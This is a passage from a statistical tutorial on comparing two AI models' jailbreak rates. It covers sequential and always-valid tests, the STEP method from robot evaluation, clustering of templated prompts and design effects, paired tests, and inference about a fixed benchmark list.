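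An evaluator with no idea of the rates can update her bets as results come in. Turner and colleagues simulated this for many pairs of rates. For each pair, they found the smallest cap on the number of prompts that gave 80% power, then compared the average number used before stopping with the fixed sample that Fisher's exact test needs for the same power. The average was very similar to Fisher's sample with no prior information, and considerably lower with a correct guess of the gap between the rates.

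Fisher's test is easy to beat on sample size because it is conservative. To distinguish rates of 12% and 8%, it needs about 745 prompts per model, while the z-test needs 695. An evaluator using a sequential test also has to budget for the maximum number of prompts it may need, which is larger than the average.

When Turner and colleagues simulated bets designed for a gap of 4 points but the real gap was much larger, the always-valid test needed more data on average than Fisher's test would have needed for that larger gap. Underestimating the difference also weakened the evidence in the SWEPIS trial of when to induce labour. The observed difference in stillbirths was larger than earlier studies had suggested, so bets restricted to the expected difference gave lower e-values than unrestricted bets.

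An extended version of the always-valid test can compare four groups at once. When the rates were equally spaced, starting from 10%, it needed fewer observations on average than the chi-square test, the usual fixed-sample method for several proportions, only once the highest and lowest rates were about 45 points apart. That is a very wide spread for four competing models.

### Setting a maximum

An always-valid test needs extra prompts partly because it allows for looks at the data that will never happen. It has no fixed end, so it must reserve some of its 5% risk for the ten-thousandth prompt, even if the evaluator has only 500. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) remove this inefficiency for robotics, where a person often has to reset the scene after each trial and researchers typically run only 10 to 60 trials. Their method, STEP,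 compares two policies, the trained programs that control a robot, using trials that either succeed or fail.

The researcher first chooses alpha and a maximum number of trials per policy. STEP then spreads the allowed risk of a false win evenly over the trials. With an alpha of 5% and a maximum of 500 trials, the limit on this risk rises by 0.01 percentage points per trial, so the risk of a false win by trial 100 is at most 1%. This resembles a spending function that uses the risk at a constant rate, but with a test after every trial.

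After n trials, the only relevant information is n and the two policies' total successes. For each n, a computer calculates which pairs of totals should end the test. It makes this stopping region as large as it can without exceeding the risk released so far. Unlikely totals use up little risk, so the computer tends to include them first. It checks the limit at about 100 success rates that the two policies might share, because the researcher doesn't know the true rate. At the edge of the region, the rule may choose randomly whether to stop, with a set probability.

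The computer does all of this before the first trial, using exact probabilities for yes-or-no results instead of the normal curve. During the evaluation, the researcher checks whether the current totals fall in a stopping region. If she reaches the maximum number of trials without entering one, she reports no decision.

Snyder and colleagues compared STEP with Turner and Grünwald's always-valid test and with an older method by Tze Leung Lai, which has a maximum number of trials but relies on the normal approximation. In one experiment, two policies attempted three simulated tasks, each with an alpha of 1% and a maximum of 500 trials. The table shows how many trials per policy each method needed to reach a decision. The figures in brackets are averages over 400 artificial data sets with the same success rates.

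| Success rates | Always-valid test | Lai's method | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4% and 38.6% | 33 (45) | 36 (60) | 36 (50) |
| 40.0% and 56.4% | 192 (233) | 125 (202) | 131 (184) |
| 0% and 3.0% | 329 (328) | 417 (410) | 225 (266) |
| All three tasks | 554 (606) | 578 (672) | 392 (499) |

Snyder and colleagues report that STEP needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. This matches the reduction relative to Lai's method in the bottom row, but that row is based on a single sequence of results for each task. Going by the averages, STEP needs 26% fewer trials than Lai's method and 18% fewer than the always-valid test.

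When the gap is wide and STEP's maximum number of trials is high, the always-valid test can need fewer trials. On a towel-folding task, a partly trained policy succeeded 56% of the time and a fully trained one 92%. With a maximum of 50 trials, STEP needed 19 on average and the always-valid test needed 21. Raising the maximum to 500 increased STEP's average to 28, because it then allowed less false-positive risk in the early trials. The always-valid test has no maximum, so its average stayed at 21.

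The follow-up paper *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, March 2026) compares several methods on 35 pairs of artificial success rates. The comparison uses 250 simulated evaluations of each pair, with up to 1,000 trials per policy. N-SCORE is the paper's new method, which also accepts scores between 0 and 1, and WSR is an older always-valid method for such scores. The power figures cover only the nine hardest pairs, in which the rates differed by 10 points.

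| Method | Average trials before a decision | Power on the hardest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| STEP | 95 | 95% |
| Always-valid test for yes-or-no results | 118 | 96% |
| N-SCORE, version for yes-or-no results | 118 | 97% |
| WSR | 225 | 59% |

STEP stopped about 19% sooner than the always-valid test, with nearly the same power. The choice of always-valid method mattered more, since WSR needed almost twice as many samples as the other two. WSR was designed to estimate one average, not to compare two.

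The maximum number of trials matters more when it is small. On five simulated household tasks with only 200 trials per policy, STEP reached a decision on four and the always-valid test on two. N-SCORE also reached a decision on four when it used partial credit for completed steps. It needed 598 trials in total across both policies, compared with 1,280 for STEP using only success or failure. Jailbreak evaluators could similarly have a judge grade how much harmful help each response gives, but they would then be comparing average harmfulness rather than jailbreak rates.

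### What carries over to prompts

STEP needs only two streams of yes-or-no results and a maximum number of trials, so an evaluator could use it for jailbreaks without changing the mathematics. For a benchmark of 500 prompts, the natural maximum is 500. Like the other methods, STEP assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the same population.

The savings are less likely to carry over to AI model evaluations. A robot laboratory usually runs its trials one after another, so stopping at trial 131 frees the robot for other work. Evaluators can send short prompts in parallel, so early stopping helps them more on long agentic tasks, where each run is expensive.

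STEP also treats the two policies' results as independent, so it does not use the pairing available when both models receive the same prompts. In the earlier paired example, the models differed on 10% of prompts, with 7% going against A and 3% against B. With pairing, a single one-sided test would need about 385 prompts for 80% power instead of 695, and an e-process with the correct bet would reach 20 after about 365 prompts on average instead of 670. Using the same prompts for both models therefore saves more prompts than switching between any of these methods.

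### An always-valid reading from a single test

*Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) argues that always-valid tests don't have to sacrifice power. It starts with an example in which the usual loss of power is large. A researcher has 100 observations from a normal distribution and wants to detect a mean 0.3 standard deviations above zero. A single z-test at the end has 91% power. A standard always-valid test has 79% if the researcher knows the true effect in advance, and 47% if she has to learn it from the data.

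Their alternative is to plan an ordinary test at N observations and, at every earlier point, calculate the probability that it will end in a win if the null hypothesis is true. For a one-sided z-test at 5%, this probability after n observations is

Φ((√(n/N) × z − 1.645)/√(1 − n/N)),

where z is the current score. It starts at 5%. Under the null hypothesis, its average is still 5% at whatever moment the researcher stops, which is what makes it always valid. At the last observation, it becomes 100% if the z-test gives a win and 0% if it doesn't, so the researcher loses no power.

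In the running example, with a single test planned at 500 prompts per model, the values are 13%, 22%, 33% and 54% at the first four looks, and then 100%. (The normal approximation makes these figures slightly inexact for jailbreak counts.)

However, the evaluator usually cannot declare a winner early. In one of Koning and van Meer's illustrations, the value is above 99.9% from the 78th of 100 observations onwards, but an extreme final observation could still overturn the result. With yes-or-no data, she can be certain slightly sooner, because the remaining prompts may become too few to change the outcome.

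She can stop earlier if she accepts some loss of power. Koning and van Meer cite a 1982 proposal by Lan and colleagues to declare a win once this probability passes a chosen level, such as 90%. The risk of a false win is then at most the final test's planned alpha divided by that level. With an alpha of 4.5% and a level of 90%, the risk is at most 4.5%/0.9 = 5%.

The interim value is more useful for changing the plan. Koning and van Meer prove that a researcher can stop at any point and use the value as the significance level for a new test on new data, while the overall risk of a false win stays at 5%. An evaluator who stops at 400 prompts in the running example can run the new test at a level of 54%, so B wins if it has no more jailbreaks than A in the new batch. If the true gap is 4 points, she would have an 85% chance of a win with the planned 100 prompts and about 96% with 300. She has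 to choose the new batch size before she sees its results.

She can't use this to rescue a test that has failed after its last planned prompt, because the value is then zero, and no result can be significant at a level of zero.

### Close models use up the benchmark

All these methods become expensive when the models are nearly equal. For two rates near p that differ by a gap d, the average gain in ln E per pair is approximately

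d²/(4p(1 − p)).

Halving the gap therefore divides the gain by four. If the true rates are 11% and 9%, an always-valid test with the correct bets needs about 2,700 pairs on average. A single test needs nearly 2,800 pairs for 80% power, because its sample size also depends on the square of the gap.

With only 500 prompts per model, the single test would detect this 2-point gap about 28% of the time. With the correct bets of 11% and 9%, the always-valid test would detect it only about 2% of the time, because E usually grows too slowly to reach 20 by then. Bolder bets of 12% and 8% would raise that to about 14%, although E would have no tendency to grow in the long run. The bets that give the shortest average wait are therefore a poor choice when the number of prompts is tightly limited.

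Robot trials show the same problem. In the 2025 paper, Snyder and colleagues tested how well a robot could put a carrot on a plate, with distracting objects in some trials. It succeeded in 68% of 100 trials when distractors were less common and in 59% when they were more common. None of the sequential methods could reach a decision on this comparison or on a second one, between two policies with success rates of 68% and 76%.

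Snyder and colleagues then assumed that the observed rates were the true ones and simulated a near-optimal test that was given those rates in advance. Even this test needed nearly 400 trials per policy for a power of about 75%, so a better stopping rule could not have given an experiment with 100 trials enough power. For 80% power, the formula for a single one-sided test gives about 350 trials for one comparison and 390 for the other.

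Ling and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their review of cheaper evaluation methods. Sequential stopping saves many prompts when two models clearly differ, but close models may need almost the full benchmark, as they did in IBM's study. If the prompts run out before the test separates the models, Ling and colleagues say the comparison should remain unresolved. An evaluator who still has to choose a model can decide by cost or speed, but shouldn't report the leader as safer.

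### Rare jailbreaks are expensive for every method

When jailbreaks are rare, most prompts provide almost no evidence. If a developer has halved the jailbreak rate from 1% to 0.5%, a single one-sided test needs about 3,680 prompts per model for 80% power. An always-valid test with the correct bets gains only 0.00086 per pair, so it needs about 3,500 pairs on average. Both figures are a little over five times those for 12% and 8%, so the two methods compare about the same at the lower rates.

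An e-value and Fisher's exact test both need at least five jailbreaks, even if all of them are of A. With only four, the e-value would stay below 20 and Fisher's one-sided p-value would be about 6%.

Even the best method, STEP, needed 266 trials on average, or about eight successes, on the simulated task with success rates of 0% and 3%. The always-valid test needed about ten successes and Lai's method about twelve. The choice of sequential method matters at such low rates because Lai's normal approximation is least accurate there.

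STEP may be harder to use with thousands of prompts. Snyder and colleagues tested it with a maximum of 500 trials per policy, which gives about 250,000 possible pairs of totals at the last trial. With 3,680 trials per policy there would be more than 13 million, although most would be too unlikely to affect the calculation. Stronger attacks would reduce the number of prompts needed under every method by producing more jailbreaks per prompt, but the evaluator would then be comparing the models on a different population of prompts.

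## Whether benchmark prompts are independent

Every sample size so far assumes that each prompt is independent evidence. But as Kaur points out, benchmark developers usually build their prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. If a template jailbreaks model A once, it will probably do so again, so ten prompts from one template give the evaluator less information than ten unrelated prompts would.

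### Three separate assumptions

Calling a set of prompts "a valid sample" can hide three assumptions. The first is that results are independent, meaning that once you know a model's overall rate, the model's result on one prompt doesn't help you predict its result on another. The second is that all the prompts come from one population. A benchmark that mixes prompts about weapons and fraud can satisfy this if its author drew every prompt at random from the same mixture. The third is that the sample size doesn't depend on the results.

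| Method | Independent results | One population | Sample size unrelated to results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at a fixed sample size | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Planned looks | Needed | Needed | Only the timetable must be unrelated |
| Always-valid test | Needed | Needed for claims about average rates | Not needed |
| Bayesian updating, usual likelihood | Needed | Needed | Not needed |

Always-valid tests remove only the third assumption, though they also tolerate violations of the second slightly better. The two-proportion bet is fair at any jailbreak rate the two models share, so the rate can change from one pair of responses to the next as long as it is always the same for both models. But if the first 100 prompts favour B and the next 100 favour A by the same amount, E could pass 20 during the first 100 even though the models are equally safe on average.

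Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, call the assumption of independent, identically distributed examples "broken beyond repair" for generative AI. Their main reason is that a good test should differ from anything in the model's training data. This affects which population to test on, but an evaluator can still draw unrelated prompts from it. They also note that a model's replies in a conversation depend on its earlier replies. The evaluator can avoid this dependence by starting a new conversation for each prompt.

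### Clusters and the design effect

A cluster is a group of prompts or responses whose results tend to agree. Examples are prompts from one template, paraphrases of one request, translations of one question, and repeated responses to one prompt. The agreement is usually incomplete. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) introduces paraphrase clusters for finding cases where a model accepts one harmless phrasing and refuses another with nearly the same meaning. Repeated responses tend to agree more closely. In *The Instability of Safety*, a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict for its prompt 92.5% of the time.

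Statisticians measure the agreement with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. It is 0 if prompts from one template agree no more than unrelated prompts do, and 1 if they always agree. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who in 1965 gave the approximation

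design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per cluster. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

Suppose that the 500 prompts for each model in the running example come from 50 templates with ten prompts each, that the two models receive different templates, and that ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so each model's 500 prompts provide about as much information as 263 independent prompts. The standard error grows by a factor of √1.9, or 1.38, and z falls from 2.11 to 1.53. The p-value rises from 0.035 to about 0.13, so B's lead is no longer significant. The lead would not be significant even if ρ were only 0.02.

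Ignoring the clustering in this example would give a false-win risk of more than 15%, slightly worse than the 14% from five uncorrected looks. An evaluator can easily make both mistakes in one evaluation, and correcting for one does not correct for the other.

Adding prompts from the same templates helps very little. With 50 templates and a correlation ρ of 0.1 between results from the same template, the effective sample size can never exceed 50/0.1 = 500, however many prompts each template produces. If distinguishing rates of 12% and 8% requires 882 independent prompts per model, 50 templates are not enough. With ten prompts per template, the comparison would need about 168 templates and 1,680 prompts.

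Spreading a fixed number of runs over more clusters therefore gives a more precise estimate. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) compares two ways of dividing 400 runs of an AI agent among tasks when differences between tasks produce five times as much variance as randomness within a task. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

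When clusters differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* recommends using the average size for m. That works if the sizes are fairly similar, but it can fail badly otherwise. Suppose one template supplies 200 of the 500 prompts and 30 others supply ten each. The average cluster has about 16 prompts, so with a ρ of 0.1 the design effect comes out as 2.5. The correct figure is 9.5, because most of the related pairs are in the big cluster.

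### What people have measured

The evaluator can avoid the approximation by calculating a clustered standard error directly from the results. For each prompt, she subtracts the overall rate from the result. She then adds up these deviations within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. A cluster's total is large if its prompts tend to fail together, whereas the deviations mostly cancel if the prompts are unrelated.

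Miller's 2024 paper applies this method to Anthropic models on two reading tests and a multilingual mathematics test.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (questions in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |

Squaring the last column gives the design effect. For DROP it is about 9.3, so the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. For MGSM, which has ten versions of each question, the ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28.

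Correlations can be far higher when a program generates the questions. The industrial maintenance benchmark in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The average ρ is about 0.90 and the design effect is about 40, so the benchmark is only as informative as around 130 independent questions. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that clustering makes almost no difference in data from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, because hardly any prompts appear twice.

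Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, looked for correlation between prompts without knowing the clusters beforehand. They recorded how eight to 14 models scored on each prompt in four benchmarks of reasoning, common sense and summarisation. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled each model's scores among the prompts, which keeps the model's average but breaks any link between prompts. They then checked whether the real prompts had more similar patterns of success and failure than the shuffled ones.

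The answer depended on the measure of similarity. On ANLI, a test of logical inference, one measure of average similarity gave a p-value of 0.0009 and another gave 0.60. The second was bound to be uninformative because it counts how often two prompts have the same result, averaged over all pairs. That average depends only on each model's total score, which shuffling doesn't change. Tests that compared the whole distribution of similarities gave very small p-values on all three benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers.

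Ailem and colleagues conclude that the prompts are related, but their test could give the same result if some prompts were simply harder than others. Most models would fail the hard prompts and pass the easy ones, so the real prompts would have more similar patterns of passes and failures than shuffled ones, even if the author drew each prompt independently. Drawing or writing prompts in groups does break independence, so the evaluator needs to know how the author made the benchmark.

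The second finding doesn't have this problem. Giving the prompts different weights changed accuracy by up to ten percentage points and moved some models five places in the ranking. On ANLI, about half of 100,000 random sets of weights reversed the order of the top two models.

Safety researchers have begun to measure or correct for clustering. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, covers 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. It reports a ρ of 0.171 and a design effect of 5.15, so the responses carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. It also reports that its published intervals are too narrow by a factor of about 2.3.

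Other studies resample whole clusters of related prompts, a method called a cluster bootstrap. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, has 1,249 test cases derived from 152 original ones. To calculate intervals, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples of the original cases, keeping all the variants of each, and recalculated the rates of unsafe actions for each sample. All 20 models acted unsafely more often when they had no safe way to proceed, and the interval for the difference excluded zero for every model. *Beyond Detection* (2026) uses the same method on 20 families of scenarios and draws the same families for every model, which preserves the pairing between models.

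None of these studies gives ρ for jailbreak prompts that share a template. The value of 0.1 is Kaur's illustration of modest clustering. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers a substitute that can be calculated without test results. It breaks each jailbreak into its component tricks, measures how many tricks each pair shares, and uses this overlap in place of a correlation. If ten equally weighted jailbreaks all overlap by half, they count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent jailbreaks. This helps avoid counting minor variants as separate attacks, but two jailbreaks can share half their tricks and still succeed on quite different models.

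### The correlation of differences

If both models receive the same prompts, the correlation that matters is between the per-prompt differences in their results. The difference is +1 if a prompt jailbreaks only A, −1 if it jailbreaks only B, and 0 otherwise. Pairing cancels most of the effect of a template that is a strong attack on both models, but it leaves any tendency of a template to work better on one model than on the other.

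Suppose the 500 paired prompts in the running example come from 50 templates with ten prompts each. For each template, the evaluator subtracts the number of prompts that jailbreak only B from the number that jailbreak only A.

| Net jailbreaks against A | Number of templates |
|---|---|
| +3 | 4 |
| +2 | 6 |
| +1 | 11 |
| 0 | 18 |
| −1 | 7 |
| −2 | 4 |

The net total is still 20, as in the earlier paired table. McNemar's test divides it by √50, because 50 prompts gave different results for the two models. To allow for clustering, she instead divides it by the square root of the sum of the squared template scores, which is 94:

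z = 20/√94 = 2.06.

The p-value is 0.039, compared with 0.005 when she treated the prompts as independent. Miller's clustered formula for paired differences gives an interval of about 0.4 to 7.6 points for B's lead. The correlation of the differences is about 0.1, the same value that made the unpaired result lose significance. The paired result remains significant because the evidence was stronger before accounting for clustering, and it would stay significant up to a correlation of about 0.12.

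Corrections for clustering can be too severe if they ignore pairing. *DiagnosticIQ* reports that clustering widens the interval for a typical score from ±1.2 points to ±7.5, and concludes that three leading models within a point of each other can't be distinguished. That may be true, but the wider interval doesn't show it, because all three models answered the same questions. In *The Granularity Gap*, a paired test on the 350 prompts still found very strong evidence of differences between generations of Gemini.

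The correlation of differences isn't always small, though. A set of templates tuned against A would keep favouring B. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Kotawala calls a gap unresolved if the benchmark is too small to detect it with 80% power. Four of the nine were unresolved when the analysis treated the questions as independent, and six when it treated the 14 subjects as clusters. Two gaps that had seemed comfortably resolved would need more than three times as many questions once clustering was taken into account.

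With clusters this large, even a tiny correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size. An average MMLU-Pro subject has about 860 questions, so a ρ of 0.005 gives a design effect of over 5. Whether subjects should count as clusters at all is debatable. They should if the evaluator wants to say which model would do better on subjects outside the benchmark. If she cares only about these 14, she has tested them all, so the choice of subjects adds no sampling error.

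### When there are only a few clusters

A clustered standard error is an estimate whose precision depends on the number of clusters. Qiu notes that it tends to be too small when there are few clusters, and that many benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources. One remedy is a stricter threshold from the t-distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal curve. The 5% threshold is 2.01 with 50 equal clusters, 2.26 with ten and 2.78 with five, compared with 1.96 under the normal curve. Bowyer and colleagues find that intervals based on the normal approximation are unreliable for small clustered data sets, and propose a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own rate.

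Small pilot studies estimate ρ too poorly to solve this problem. Qiu cites simulations of medical trials in which the pilot was usually too small for planning the main trial. An evaluator could plan for a ρ at the high end of her plausible range, or add clusters so that the answer depends less on her guess at ρ.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an effect on harmful responses whose significance depends on the test used. The study used 20 items with 84 responses each, 1,680 in total. The standard large-sample test gave a p-value of 0.025, but a bootstrap that resampled whole items gave 0.18. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result because harmful responses almost vanished in some resamples, which made the bootstrap unstable, and because the effect had the same direction in 99.5% of resamples. The bootstrap is unstable here, but large-sample tests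 are also doubtful with only 20 items, so it seems safer to call the effect suggestive.

### 328 prompts or 1,640 responses?

Evaluators need to state whether they counted prompts or responses. For example, according to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total.

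If the prompt is the unit, the rate is 4/328, or 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't give enough information to calculate the rate per response. If a prompt counted when any of its five responses was harmful, there could be from four to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the 1,640 responses. Dividing four by 1,640 would mix the two units and assume that each of the four prompts produced only one harmful response.

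Even with a full count of harmful responses, the 1,640 responses would not be independent. According to the card, one of the flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of the sampled responses, far more often than the other prompts did. Miller advises averaging the responses to each prompt and calculating the standard error from those averages, which makes the number of prompts the sample size.

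Repeated verdicts from a judge are not independent either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that ten ratings of one item by the same language model are worth between one and two independent ratings.

When people attack a model by hand, the appropriate unit can be larger still. An expert may send a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the last reply. Kaur counts all hundred as one trial, because an independent repetition would have to start again with a different operator or random seed. Kaur also found that none of nine public reports on leading models gave enough information about dependence to interpret its harm rates. Kaur recommends that evaluators publish the unit, the number of responses per prompt, and ρ or an upper limit for it.

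When a test finds no harmful responses, clustering also raises the upper limit on the true rate. For 520 independent prompts, that limit is 0.57% with 95% confidence, as calculated earlier. If the prompts instead came from 52 templates with a ρ of 0.1, the limit would be about 0.8% under the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends, in which each template has its own rate. Using the effective sample size of 274 in the usual formula would give 1.1%, but Kaur warns against this shortcut because the design effect describes variance and the formula is for whole numbers of independent trials.

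### Why always-valid tests fail too

An always-valid test's guarantee holds only if each new bet is fair given everything the evaluator has already seen, and related prompts break that condition.

The earlier paired bet multiplies the evaluator's money by 1.4 when a prompt jailbreaks only A and by 0.6 when it jailbreaks only B. Suppose the models are equally safe overall, but each template that jailbreaks only one of them does so on all ten of its prompts, and that model is equally likely to be A or B. If the first such template jailbreaks A, her initial $1 becomes 1.4¹⁰, or about $29, and she declares B safer. If it jailbreaks B, she is left with less than a cent. The average is about $14.50, whereas a fair bet would average $1, and she has a 50% chance of wrongly declaring B safer on that first template.

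After the first prompt, the bettor already knew the results of the other nine, but the bet paid her as if each were a new coin toss. Real templates are less extreme, but the error is in the same direction whenever results within a cluster tend to agree.

Wang (2026), in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, tests whether models can read share-price charts. Charts from the same episode, meaning the same asset and period, give related results, so Wang bets on one score per episode. The same approach works for prompts that share a template.

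### One bet per template

For each template, the evaluator divides the net number of jailbreaks against A by ten, which gives a score between −1 and +1. She then multiplies her money by

1 + λ × score,

where λ is a stake between 0 and 1 that she sets before seeing the template's results. If A is no more vulnerable than B on average across templates, the average score is zero or below, so the average multiplier is at most 1. This holds however strongly the ten prompts in a template are related, as long as the templates themselves are independent draws from one population.

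With λ = 1, each template that went against A by three prompts multiplies her money by 1.3, and each template that went against B by two prompts multiplies it by 0.8. After all 50 templates in the table, E is 4.8, compared with 61 when she treated the prompts as independent.

Some of this fall comes from a limit on the stake. B could lose a template ten to nil, so a λ above 1 could make her wealth negative. Wang also allows e-values based on symmetry. If the models are interchangeable within each template, a score of +3 is as likely as −3, and she can bet on the sign without that limit. Even the best such bet in hindsight would have given an e-value of only about 9. She therefore can't declare B safer with either version, although a single planned test that accounted for the templates would have given p = 0.039.

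She should also check the result only between templates. The bet is fair for a completed template, but if she stopped partway through one because its first few prompts had gone against A, she would be counting a lucky start and leaving out the rest. If her money runs out in the middle of a template, she can report the value of E from the end of the last complete one.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) applies the same rule to a wider range of problems, including online experiments in which each user contributes many results. The sample size is the number of completed clusters, and results within a cluster can be related in any way. The test is easy to calculate because it builds on ordinary clustered standard errors, but the general version's guarantee is only approximate and relies on a large number of clusters. An evaluator with 20 templates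 would do better with the exact bets above.

An evaluator who has already calculated separate e-values from related prompts can't multiply them, but she can average them, which *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) confirms is valid under any form of dependence. Suppose she translates one set of prompts into ten languages and gets an e-value of 5 in each. Multiplying them would give nearly ten million, but the average is 5, which is weak evidence.

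### Shuffling adds no independent prompts

Shuffling a benchmark makes early batches resemble later ones, which protects an evaluator who looks at interim results, but it doesn't make the prompts independent. A set of 500 prompts produces the same final rates in any order, with the same uncertainty.

Shuffling only changes the order in which related prompts arrive. With 50 templates of ten prompts each, the first 100 shuffled prompts come from about 45 templates, with about two from each. Later prompts nearly always come from templates already seen. If ρ is 0.1, the first 100 prompts provide about as much information as 85 independent prompts, and the last 100 add the equivalent of only about 30 more.

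This affects both kinds of sequential test. In a group sequential test with a spending function, she would have collected about 32% of the information after sending 100 prompts, which is only 20% of the total. In an always-valid test, shuffling makes the error harder to notice, but a bet that treats a repeated template as new is still unfair, because she has some idea of how it will turn out even 200 prompts later. Wang makes the same point about share-price charts, where random order removes quirks of the sequence but not the dependence within an episode.

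She can instead shuffle the templates and send all the prompts from one before starting the next. Early batches then resemble later ones on average, and each batch of ten templates adds the same amount of information. She can check the results whenever she finishes a template.

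## What a fixed benchmark can stand for

Suppose an evaluator sends AdvBench's 520 prompts to models A and B, and B has fewer jailbreaks. She can say that B is safer on AdvBench, which is a claim about the jailbreak rate on these particular prompts. She can also say that B is safer against attacks like those in AdvBench, which is a claim about the rate in the super-population that she imagines AdvBench to represent. Most of the earlier calculations were about this second rate.

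### The case for each target

The rate on the list is well defined, and anyone with the prompts and the models can check it. The super-population is much vaguer, because benchmark authors write and select prompts instead of drawing them at random from a known set. For some practical questions, only the list matters. For example, a developer who has patched a model against 500 known attacks wants to know how many of them still work. *CELEUS* (2026), which presents a method for choosing responses to score, calls the rate on the list the natural target when a benchmark is a fixed or deliberately curated collection.

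The argument for estimating the rate over the super-population is that attackers won't confine themselves to the list. If a new model has merely learned to refuse 500 published prompts, its rate on them is very weak evidence of how it will respond to new ones. A release decision depends on those future prompts, so the evaluator needs the super-population rate even if she can define it only roughly.

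The same data can settle how two models compared on a benchmark but leave open how they compare on other prompts. Suppose both models in the running example received the same first 100 prompts, and ten of these jailbroke only A while four jailbroke only B. If those 100 prompts are the whole benchmark, B's jailbreak rate on it was 6 points lower, and this difference doesn't need to be estimated. The result is weak evidence about other prompts, because 14 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 about 18% of the time.

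### After the whole list

Once the evaluator has run every prompt on the list, the only uncertainty about the list comes from randomness in the models' responses. Suppose that 75 of 500 prompts each jailbreak A 80% of the time, 50 each jailbreak B 80% of the time, and the others never work. The expected totals are then 60 jailbreaks of A and 40 of B, as in the running example. The standard error of the gap from random responses alone is about 0.9 points, so the 95% interval for B's lead on this list runs from about 2.2 to 5.8 points. Sending each prompt five times cuts the standard error to 0.4 points, and more responses would shrink it towards zero.

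If each model always gives the same response to a given prompt, an evaluator needs a test for the list only when she has run part of it. Even then, the results for the prompts she has run are known, so only the rest are uncertain. For a random selection of n prompts from a list of N, statisticians multiply the ordinary standard error by √(1 − n/N). Suppose she has run 400 randomly selected prompts from a list of 500, and 28 of the 400 jailbroke only model A while 12 jailbroke only model B. McNemar's test gives z = 16/√40 = 2.5 for the super-population. For the list, the standard error is multiplied by √0.2, or about 0.45, so z rises to 5.7. If the list had 100,000 prompts, this correction would leave the standard error almost unchanged.

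### Ten prompts without replacement

An evaluator who works through a shuffled list without repeating a prompt is sampling without replacement, so her results are not independent. If four of ten prompts jailbreak model A, the first prompt drawn has a 40% chance of doing so. If it does, three of the remaining nine will work, and the chance for the second falls to 33%.

An exact sequential test is still possible despite this dependence, because the shuffle determines how the chances change. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) gives an e-process for this situation. As before, a prompt scores +1 if it jailbreaks only A, −1 if only B, and 0 otherwise. The null hypothesis is that B is no safer than A on this list, meaning that all the prompts' scores sum to zero or less.

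Suppose the scores so far add up to s and n prompts remain. If the null hypothesis is true, the remaining scores must average b = −s/n or less. The evaluator therefore multiplies her money by

1 + η × (score − b)/(1 + b),

where η is a stake between 0 and 1 that she fixes in advance. Because the order is random, the next score averages at most b under the null hypothesis, so the multiplier averages at most 1. Here is a list of ten prompts with η set to 0.5.

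| Prompt | Which model it jailbreaks | b before the prompt | Multiplier | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A only | 0 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| 2 | A only | −0.11 | 1.63 | 2.4 |
| 3 | Neither | −0.25 | 1.17 | 2.8 |
| 4 | A only | −0.29 | 1.90 | 5.4 |
| 5 | A only | −0.50 | 2.50 | 13.5 |
| 6 | Neither | −0.80 | 3.00 | 40.5 |

The sixth prompt triples her money even though it jailbreaks neither model. Before it, the scores added up to 4 and five prompts remained. If B were no safer than A, at least four of those five would have to jailbreak only B, so the sixth would have at most a 1 in 5 chance of being a tie. A tie triples her money and a prompt that jailbreaks only B halves it, so the bet is fair, since 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

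E has passed 20, so by Ville's inequality she can declare B safer on this list with at most a 5% risk of a false win. She isn't certain, because the last four prompts could all jailbreak only B and tie the two models. She will be certain as soon as one of those prompts gives any other result.

The evidence about the super-population is much weaker. If each prompt were a fresh draw, b would stay at zero, a tie would leave her money unchanged, and the four prompts that jailbroke only A would multiply it by 1.5⁴, or about 5.1.

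### A demonstration on HellaSwag

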